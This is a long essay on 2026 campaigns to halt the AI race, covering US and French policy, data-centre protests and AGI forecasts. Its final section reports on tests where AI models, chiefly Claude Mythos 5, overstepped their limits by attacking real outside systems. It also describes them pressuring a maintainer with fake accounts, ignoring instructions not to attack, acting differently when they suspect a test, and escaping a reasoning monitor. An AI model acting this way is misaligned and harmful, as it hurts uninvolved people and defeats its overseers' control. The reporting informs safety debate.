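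A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did, makes no agreement and so takes little legal risk. Kaplan likewise describes Pachocki's limits as something that companies could "individually" adopt. The conditional pause that Stop the AI Race demanded in March would probably be harder to defend, because each company's promise would depend on the others'. Legislation avoids this problem, because companies that all obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. A treaty would too, if governments carried it out through their own laws.

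### Speed, competition and China

Company commitments and state laws could come sooner than a treaty. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows down, and that preventing a catastrophe may take a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He therefore advises campaigners to lobby California and to press companies directly, as Stop the AI Race did until the autumn.

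The campaigners reply that competition will weaken any voluntary limit. Stop the AI Race made this argument months before the November announcements, citing Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. OpenAI partly agrees. Altman and Brockman say the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asks governments to set common safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and supports mandatory national requirements.

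Some critics think the promised slowdown is too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

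National rules could force every American company to slow down together, but they would not bind China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States slowed down enough to gain the year or two that he hoped for in September, it could use up its whole lead. To address this, Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports to China, which should slow Chinese companies as well, while working with Beijing on safety.

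Lifland doubts that this would be enough, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He would want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing regardless, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

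## The case for continuing to compete

The marchers addressed two governments, and the American one openly argues against stopping. The Trump administration fears falling behind China, expects large economic and medical gains from AI, and distrusts international rules. France entered the race late and has been trying to catch up.

### From the Paris summit to "guardrails"

In February 2025 France hosted an international AI summit at the Grand Palais, close to the route of the 2026 march. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said such conferences were often too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He argued that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

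Vance expected AI to improve healthcare, strengthen national security and create jobs, and to make workers more productive without ever replacing them. He credited America's light regulation for its lead, and cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. He also worried that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones, which can afford lawyers. He said small firms face endless compliance costs under Europe's data protection law, and that some block European users to avoid them.

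Vance wanted international regulation that fosters AI rather than strangling it. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". But he also told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

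The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. Sixty-one other countries signed it, including China, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. The American government did not immediately give a reason, Reuters reported, though Vance's speech suggests one. A treaty with fifteen articles and a team of inspectors might satisfy the British complaint about clarity, but it would require far more of the United States than the declaration did.

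In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By September, the AI company heads Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for stronger government oversight than President Trump wanted, and Altman also wanted the government's help with international coordination. Trump replied on 13 September that he worried about giving up America's edge over China, and that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

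The next day he went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which he said the country already had. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia and an influential voice on the White House's AI policy, agreed that people were too alarmed. Huang may have been sincere, but a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

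On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi in Washington, Trump rejected both slowing AI development and cooperating with China on it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he signed the order that renamed AI "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. Marking the industry accord of the same day, Vance praised cooperation with AI companies as preferable to regulation, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

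Trump softened a little in early November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the American broadcaster CBS, and he was open to working on them with the Democrats, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He didn't say which guardrails he meant, and he did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Ten days later in Shenzhen, he again opposed "any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He had moved from denying the danger to calling it manageable, a real change that brought him little closer to a treaty.

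### The argument from the American lead

The administration wants to win the AI race because, it writes on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". To that end, it has sped up permits for data centres, encouraged allies to buy American chips and models as a package, and started the Genesis Mission, in which fifteen federal agencies work with industry and national laboratories to use AI in science.

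If the administration is right about the rewards, a joint stop looks much worse to the United States than it did in the two-country example, where it gave each country 3 points instead of 2. Suppose the United States expects to win if both countries race, and so expects 4 points. A joint stop would then leave the United States a point worse off, unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 10%. Better inspection would not help, because the United States would be worse off under the agreement even if China kept it.

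This is a coherent reason to refuse a treaty, even for someone who doesn't think the danger is a hoax. But it requires confidence in the American lead, and Trump's statements about that lead are not very consistent. In September he said the United States was leading China "by a lot". A country that far ahead could adopt some safeguards without dropping to a deep second place. If the lead is only the 6 to 12 months that Amodei describes, the fear of losing it makes more sense, but so does the worry that nobody will be far enough ahead to have time for safety.

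Trump also told CBS that China had no restrictions of the kind he feared. That is wrong as a general statement, because China requires companies to register public chatbots with a regulator and to label AI-generated content. But its rules mostly cover the content AI may produce and do little to limit how capable it may become, so he has a point about the rules that matter most to the marchers.

The economic argument has a similar problem. Vance told the Paris summit that restrictions would unfairly benefit the companies already on top. Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Both could be right about different rules, since paperwork requirements tend to protect big companies, while a ban on building the next generation of models would hit them hardest.

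MIRI's draft treaty contains both kinds of rule, and Vance's concern for startups and graduate students applies to it fairly well. The draft requires supervision of any training run above 10²² FLOP. A single Nvidia H100 chip could do that much computation in about 7,000 hours, and renting it at $2 an hour would cost very roughly $14,000. A university group can afford that, but may not be able to pay for the two inspectors or wait for their approval.

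### France and the fear of dependence

French leaders have a different reason to compete, though they do not expect to win the race outright. They fear that a country without its own AI will depend on foreign suppliers for technology that its hospitals, companies and army cannot do without. A supplier could raise the price, impose its own rules on the models' output, or cut off access.

The American government gave them a recent example days before the Shenzhen summit when, according to Business Standard, it issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for advanced chips. The rule is aimed at Chinese customers, but it also shows other countries that the United States controls the chips. Vance had promised in Paris that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries, but the French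 fear having to rely on a partner that can restrict chips in this way.

President Emmanuel Macron has responded by seeking investment. On the eve of the 2025 summit he announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France, much of it for data centres, and compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project. The two sums are similar per head, since the United States has about five times as many people. France also gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Macron offered investors "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill" (Associated Press, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025).

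The European Commission also announced a plan at the same summit to mobilise €200 billion for AI across the European Union, including four very large computing centres for training models. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted all European scientists and companies, not just the biggest firms, to be able to develop the most advanced models, ITPro reported. Da Rui and Fournes want to suspend the training of such models.

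The company with the most to gain is Mistral, which makes France's best-known general-purpose models. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Fournes describes the industry's goal in similar terms, but thinks the industry might reach it.

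Mensch considered the influence of American AI companies on other countries' cultures a more immediate threat. In July 2025 Mistral joined a call for a two-year pause in applying the European Union's AI rules. Models have become far more capable since Mensch made his remarks about God, so he may have changed his mind.

Investment on this scale only partly reduces French dependence. Much of Macron's €109 billion was due to come from abroad, including the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and the new data centres run largely on Nvidia's chips. Even so, a country with its own engineers and models has more choices than one with neither. If an American company withdrew its best model, French hospitals could switch to a somewhat worse one from Mistral.

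The fear of dependence is a good argument against France stopping alone, but a weaker one against the treaty the marchers want. If the American companies stopped too, France would no longer fall further behind them, and might be better placed than it is now. But under MIRI's draft, a French developer with a medium-sized training run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the council that sets policy would at first have no French member. A government that dislikes depending on American companies is unlikely to be much happier depending on the American and Chinese governments.

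No reply to the march or its demand has turned up from the French government, a political party or a candidate in the 2027 presidential election. Politicians may well have taken a position without being asked about this march in particular. The march was also easy to ignore because it was small and took place on a busy Saturday.

### The cost of delay

If AI is going to cure diseases, a pause will delay the cures, and people will die waiting for them. This objection does not depend on who wins the race, and it would still apply if every country kept the treaty.

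Some medical benefits of AI are already measurable. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists used AI to help read one group's mammograms, while two radiologists read each mammogram from the other group, as is usual. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening rather than later, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

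The trial has not shown that fewer women died in the AI group. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in that group, but the difference could be due to chance. Still, earlier detection usually makes breast cancer easier to treat, so a hospital that waited several years to adopt such a system would probably harm some of its patients.

A rough calculation helps to compare this sort of cost with the danger the marchers fear. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent a share s of those deaths, and that a treaty delays it by T years. The delay then costs 60 million × s × T lives. If the treaty also lowers the chance of human extinction by d, it saves 8 billion × d lives on average, counting only people alive today. It saves more lives than it costs if

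d > 0.0075 × s × T.

If the treaty delayed AI by five years and AI would prevent one death in ten, 30 million more people would die because of the delay. To make up for that, the treaty would have to lower the chance of extinction by just under 0.4 percentage points. If the delay were twenty years and AI would prevent half of all deaths, 600 million more people would die, and the treaty would have to lower the chance of extinction by 7.5 points.

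These inputs are guesses, and the formula counts saving a ninety-year-old the same as saving a child. Extinction would also kill the children and prevent future generations from being born, so the real threshold is probably lower. But the calculation shows that supporters of a treaty can't treat the harm from delay as negligible, particularly when MIRI's researchers expect their halt to last decades. Someone who is optimistic about medicine and thinks the danger is below 1% has good reason to oppose a long halt.

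### What could continue under a ban

The campaigners reply that a ban on superintelligence would leave existing and specialised AI alone. This is a complete answer for mammography. The Swedish system only reads breast X-rays, and the trial began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so no sensible ban would affect it.

Some of the best scientific AI is in the same position. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. It took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so under MIRI's draft anyone could train an equivalent system without asking permission. A larger protein model, ESM3, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly over the general limit, so a successor would need one of the draft's exceptions. That would mean some delay and paperwork, but medical research would continue.

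The reply is much less convincing for general-purpose AI. Vance expects AI to make the whole economy more productive, and Amodei hopes for rapid progress across medicine. Both are counting on models that can do many kinds of skilled work, including research for which no specialised system yet exists. A tool that finds tumours cannot plan a clinical trial or read ten thousand papers on a rare disease. Today's chatbots can do some of this, but the draft would bar developers from training better ones at anything like the present scale.

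How much the world would lose therefore depends on which restrictions the campaigners win. If governments banned only superintelligence, as the San Francisco marchers asked, general-purpose models could keep improving until they came near that line, wherever it was. Patients might get many of the benefits with little delay, but companies could also get much closer to superintelligence than under the broader proposals. Da Rui and Fournes' moratorium on training the most capable systems would give up more of the benefits, and MIRI's draft would give up still more because it also restricts research into cheaper training.

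None of this would reassure Trump, whose main concern is staying ahead of China, because better mammograms would not keep the United States in the lead. The French might find it more attractive, because if countries competed mainly in specialised AI, French companies would start much closer to the leaders than they are in the race to build the most capable general-purpose models.

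## Critics who object to AI for other reasons

Many of the people who protested against AI in Europe in November 2026 were worried about what the industry already does rather than about superintelligence. It uses a great deal of electricity and water, replaces or monitors workers, supplies armies and police forces, and makes a few large companies more powerful. Their main demand was a halt to new data centres, the buildings that house the chips AI runs on.

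### The protests of 5 to 7 November

On 5 November the Paris branch of Les Soulèvements de la Terre ("Earth Uprisings"), a French environmental movement best known for fighting large irrigation reservoirs, held an evening on resisting AI at a circus venue in the east of the city. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde*, it was to open with a workshop on replacing big technology companies' software with free alternatives. One round table would cover the supply chain, including the land AI takes up and the "click workers" who prepare its data, and another would cover AI in farming and in repression, and what the organisers call technofascism.

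The evening was part of the European days of action on 6 and 7 November. Stop Dirty Data Centres, a new coalition of more than 100 groups, called for these protests to demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres. *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki, 2026) explains that a moratorium is a temporary legal halt. Singapore, for example, stopped approving data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022, more selectively. The European Commission, by contrast, wants to at least triple the European Union's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

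*Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) reports about a dozen actions. In Amsterdam, hundreds of people forced their way onto the building site of a Microsoft data centre, and some climbed onto the roof. The group behind the action says the site will use as much electricity as all the city's households and delay 30,000 new homes. Microsoft replied that it respected peaceful protest but did not condone breaking the law. Police arrested up to 200 people, which may be more than turned out in San Francisco a week later.

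GreenVoice's petition *Data centers partout, démocratie nulle part* asks the French prime minister and two other ministers for a public debate and a moratorium on new "mega" data centres. According to the petition, France had 354 data centres in October 2026, with another 114 on the way. In Châteauroux, where Google plans to build one, the mayor and three deputies announced their resignation over the project's secrecy. Hiver (2026) reported in *«On n'en veut pas»* that local groups like those in Châteauroux have begun to coordinate nationally.

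Celnik (2026), in *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)*, reports that 80 data centre projects in France would use as much electricity as 18 nuclear reactors produce. France has 57 reactors, so this is nearly a third of them. But in 2024 France exported about 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, roughly the output of 14 reactors. It could therefore power most of these projects without building new power plants, though its neighbours would probably burn more gas to replace the exports. Many of the projects may never be built.

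### Work, surveillance, war and corporate power

The French coalition Hiatus objects to AI on broader grounds. It formed in early 2025, just before the Paris summit at which Vance spoke, and its members include the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The leaders of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, and of the teachers' union SNES-FSU signed its manifesto, *AI against human, social and environmental rights* (2025).

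The coalition argues that AI takes skills away from workers in fields ranging from farming to the arts, and gives managers more control over them. It also objects to the exploitation of workers in poorer countries who help build and maintain AI systems, and to governments' use of AI alongside cuts to public services. It demands democratic control of the technology and "a drastic limitation of its uses", according to La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025).

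Hiatus thinks Europe has probably already lost the AI race, and that governments invoke the race to silence critics and justify public spending. It therefore wants France to stop trying to keep up, whatever other countries do, whereas the marchers want the two leading countries to stop together.

This makes sense given Hiatus's concerns. A country that quits the AI race on its own may be no safer from superintelligence, but a village that blocks a data centre avoids its noise and water use even if the company builds elsewhere. The argument works less well for jobs, because a French translator can lose work to a chatbot running in Virginia. A data-centre moratorium would not help the translator, but limits on how French employers use AI might.

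Much of the surveillance that worries civil-liberties groups needs very little computing power. In 2024 La Quadrature du Net and other groups challenged an algorithm in France's highest administrative court that the family benefits agency uses to choose whom to investigate. They had found that being poor or unemployed raised a person's suspicion score. The algorithm is a fairly simple statistical model, so a treaty on superintelligence would not affect it.

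The military objection to AI is partly about money. Devillet (2026) argues in *IA et data centers* that AI companies reduce the risk on their investments by making themselves necessary to armies and security services. A company that has spent billions on data centres needs customers who will keep paying, and a defence ministry is less likely than most to cancel when trends change. Devillet, a member of Le nuage était sous nos pieds ("The cloud was beneath our feet"), a collective that documents data centres, sees opposing data centres as a way of opposing war.

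The French government argues that the country needs its own data centres to avoid depending on foreigners. Critics of corporate power reply that building data centres in France does not make the country independent if their owners and tenants are foreign. GreenVoice says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 70% of Europe's cloud market, and that companies like them will account for 70% of the demand for data centres over the next three years. The operator DATA4 may look French, but it belongs entirely to Brookfield Infrastructure Partners, which is registered in Bermuda, according to SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*.

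Not everyone at the November events opposed all data centre construction. At a conference of opponents in Berlin, Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki that Europe needs data centres for its sovereignty, but should first decide what it wants to use AI for. Max Schulze, who directs the digital rights group Leitmotiv, asked why anyone would build more when Germany uses only 35% of its existing capacity. That figure doesn't settle the question, because AI chips need more power and cooling than many older buildings can supply.

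### Who asked for what

The Paris notice contains only one demand, the agreement between Trump and Xi. It lists Stop the AI Race and Pause IA as partners, so it is reasonable evidence of what the two groups agreed to ask for in Paris. However, L'Agenda Militant Indépendant lists the march under both ecology and surveillance, which suggests that somebody expected it to appeal to people with those concerns.

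A notice posted for San Francisco has a much longer list of demands, which also includes an end to building data centres, to automating jobs and schooling, and to military AI. Its author is unclear, so the list shouldn't be taken as the programme of Stop the AI Race, let alone of Pause IA. It also doesn't resemble the campaign's earlier demands. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the campaign's San Francisco march in July because its only demand was a conditional pause by the companies. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

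| Text | Who wrote it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Paris march notice | An unnamed group, with Stop the AI Race and Pause IA | A Trump–Xi agreement to stop the AI arms race |
| San Francisco notice | Unclear | Also an end to data-centre building, the automation of jobs and schooling, and military AI |
| European call to action | Stop Dirty Data Centres | A moratorium on large data centres until the public has decided what it needs |
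| French petition | Groups taking part in the days of action | A moratorium on new mega data centres and a public debate |
| Manifesto | Hiatus | Democratic control of AI and far fewer uses of it |

The French prime minister could do a lot about the petition but very little about a Trump–Xi agreement. In February, PauseAI had at least asked the European Union to start treaty negotiations, which the EU has the power to do.

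### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of AI think the treaty campaigners do damage. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the best-known version of this criticism in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary powerful minds and away from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They also thought such warnings fed the hype about AI, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound impressive. The French critics have been less combative. Hiatus's manifesto and Stop Dirty Data Centres' long list of reasons don't mention extinction.

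In 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran online experiments on 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This is good evidence about ordinary readers but weaker evidence about ministers and journalists, who have to choose which issues to work on. When Britain held a summit on the dangers of frontier models in 2023, more than 100 unions and other groups complained that it had left out the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

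The hosts of the 2025 Paris summit gave the extreme dangers of AI much less attention, which should have helped critics of its present harms if talk of extinction had been their main obstacle. Instead, Macron used the summit to seek investment in the data centres they oppose. The desire for growth and the fear of falling behind seem to have hurt the critics' cause far more than the fear of extinction did.

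The charge of flattery is partly right. Investors may well hear a warning about superintelligence as a promise of enormous profits, and some of the loudest warnings come from people selling AI. But a warning can be true even if it helps a company. Jensen Huang would not have complained that people were too alarmed if such warnings were always convenient for the industry. The charge was also easier to make in 2023 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems.

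Critics of AI's present harms can also exaggerate its importance. The French computer engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer generally agrees with the groups behind Hiatus, but he thought their manifesto was misdirected because it gave AI too large a role (Bortzmeyer, 2025). Managers monitored workers and governments cut public services long before chatbots existed.

Some supporters of a treaty reply that the same race drives both the present harms and the danger of extinction. The march organisers don't appear to have answered the critics directly, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes a similar argument. It describes a "race to replace" people, first in creative and caring roles and then in most jobs and decisions, which concentrates power in unaccountable institutions. Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon both signed it, and AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over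 AI* (2026) reported that labour unions and faith groups also backed it.

The reply is convincing for data centres. The French petition itself attributes the building boom to the AI race, and companies that stopped trying to train ever larger models would need fewer new buildings. The reply is much weaker for surveillance, because the benefits agency's algorithm has nothing to do with the rivalry between OpenAI and its competitors, or between Washington and Beijing. It also does not show that ending the race would undo the harm to jobs. Employers could keep replacing people with existing models, and companies would still need data centres to run them.

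### Measures both groups could support

Critics with different objections to AI have already marched together. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised a march in London on 28 February 2026, in which hundreds of people walked past AI companies' offices, according to *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026). Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) says some marchers were worried about energy and water and others about a loss of control, and that they were asking for a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists what appears to be the same event as the "March for AI Safety".

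Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres* (2026) reported that the London marchers also wanted the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then decide how the country should use it. Both groups can easily support this because each expects to persuade the assembly, though it could decide against one of them.

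A freeze on large data centres is a more concrete possibility. In July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose one, suspending permits for a year for sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to Clubic's *New York, premier État américain à imposer un moratoire* (2026). A freeze helps critics of data centres by giving relief to people who live nearby, and treaty campaigners by slightly slowing the growth in compute.

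New York's limit on data centres would do little about superintelligence. A site just below the limit could power about 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in roughly twenty hours. Conversely, the treaty would let large data centres keep running today's models under supervision, so people living nearby might not notice any difference.

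The two groups would also lift a freeze for different reasons. Stop Dirty Data Centres would lift it once people had decided what they need. If they chose a large data centre powered by clean electricity, Pause IA would still object to anyone training a frontier model in it.

A public register of large data centres might suit both groups better. One placard in Amsterdam read "Right to Know!" A register listing each site's owner, electricity use and water use would give neighbours much of what they wanted. If it also listed the chips, treaty inspectors would have some of the information they need from the start. But governments might want to keep the chip data secret, which would divide the two groups again.

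These critics and the marchers would find it harder to agree on enforcement. People who oppose data centres because of their role in war would be unlikely to support the military strikes in MIRI's draft, and a digital rights group might also dislike the draft's limits on research and on privately held chips. Many marchers would probably find Hiatus's demand for far fewer uses of AI too broad.

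## Whether the danger is great enough to justify a stop

Trazzi's warning of an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone would come true only if AI became much more capable within a few years, people lost control of it, and it then did enormous harm. Many people accept one of these steps and doubt the others. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 but thinks it will be easy to control has little reason to march, and someone who expects it in 2060 might march but would feel less urgency.

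### How soon

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The poll defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

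Those dates leave out the one in five chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert also gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives before 2065. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A 20% chance within thirteen years is not remote, especially if a treaty takes several years to negotiate.

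Others expect powerful AI much sooner. On the eve of the march, the podcaster Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Two weeks later he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed less than he had expected, and both thought the world needed a plan. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The safety researcher Paul Christiano does want a pause in frontier research. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his estimate, which is the most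 alarming of all.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | AGI, as defined above | 80% by 2100; 2050 if it happens |
| Median superforecaster | The same | 80% by 2100; 2047 if it happens |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
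| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |

Part of the gap arises because the rows describe different events. An AI that outperforms most good accountants and lawyers at a reasonable price may still be well short of superintelligence.

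Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far recursive self-improvement can go if AI finds more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster or slower.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and efficiency rises a thousandfold. If each takes 20% more time, the same ten doublings take 26 years. Researchers have seen few doublings under anything like these conditions, so two well-informed people can make forecasts that differ by decades.

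Recent results support the shorter forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was more than four fifths of the increase the experts had expected over eight months. The progress was less sudden than it looks, because METR had only just measured the model, but the panel had not allowed for it.

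Patel points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Around October 2026, an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord responded to such results by saying there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model and can try thousands of methods.

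AI has also started to speed up AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. After three months inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.

One reader quoted in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) said he used AI every day at work and saw nothing like this. Patel agrees that models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and has argued this for a year and a half. Both could be right if AI is much better at research that a computer can check than at ordinary office work.

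The panel answered before the autumn's results, and its experts had already raised their estimate of AI's importance since 2025. If the institute asked them again now, they would probably give earlier dates. Superintelligence within three years is no longer a fringe forecast, though it is far from certain, and the marchers' case for a stop does not depend on certainty.

### Whether people could control it

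In 2026, models from several companies broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. These incidents are the best available evidence of how well developers control their most capable models.

In September, Anthropic described four incidents of its own. In each, testers had given a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. A setup mistake had left it connected to the internet, and it attacked systems unrelated to the exercise. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

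The company at first blamed the incidents mostly on operational failure, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models. It found that they tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no indication of anything this serious.

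The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises, according to its incident report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It did no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) called the incident serious.

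Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tried to find out why this had happened. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person, it usually answered correctly.

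This is strong evidence for part of the marchers' argument. Anthropic had evidently taught Mythos 5 the right answer, but the model did not reliably act on it in the middle of a long and difficult task. The problem also goes beyond one model. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of the eight models tested, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Several of those that stopped short gave practical obstacles, rather than concern about harm, as their main reason, and a more capable model would presumably meet fewer obstacles.

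But neither investigation found anything close to an AI takeover. Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden their actions, worked together, or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The testers had also switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot switch off, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to hack something. The marchers fear an AI that people can no longer stop, and these models did not try to avoid being stopped. Mythos 5 was still unscrupulous in carrying out its task, which is a serious problem in a model that a company might leave working alone for a day.

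Anthropic's newer models appear to behave better. In the company's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time. In the British tests, the still newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the newer models also recognise more often that they are being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from models behaving well when they suspect a test. Without knowing this, a developer can't be very confident about how its next model will behave outside the laboratory.

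Monitoring helps, but has a similar weakness. Anthropic's newest live monitors would have caught the incidents as they happened. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated.

### How much harm it could do

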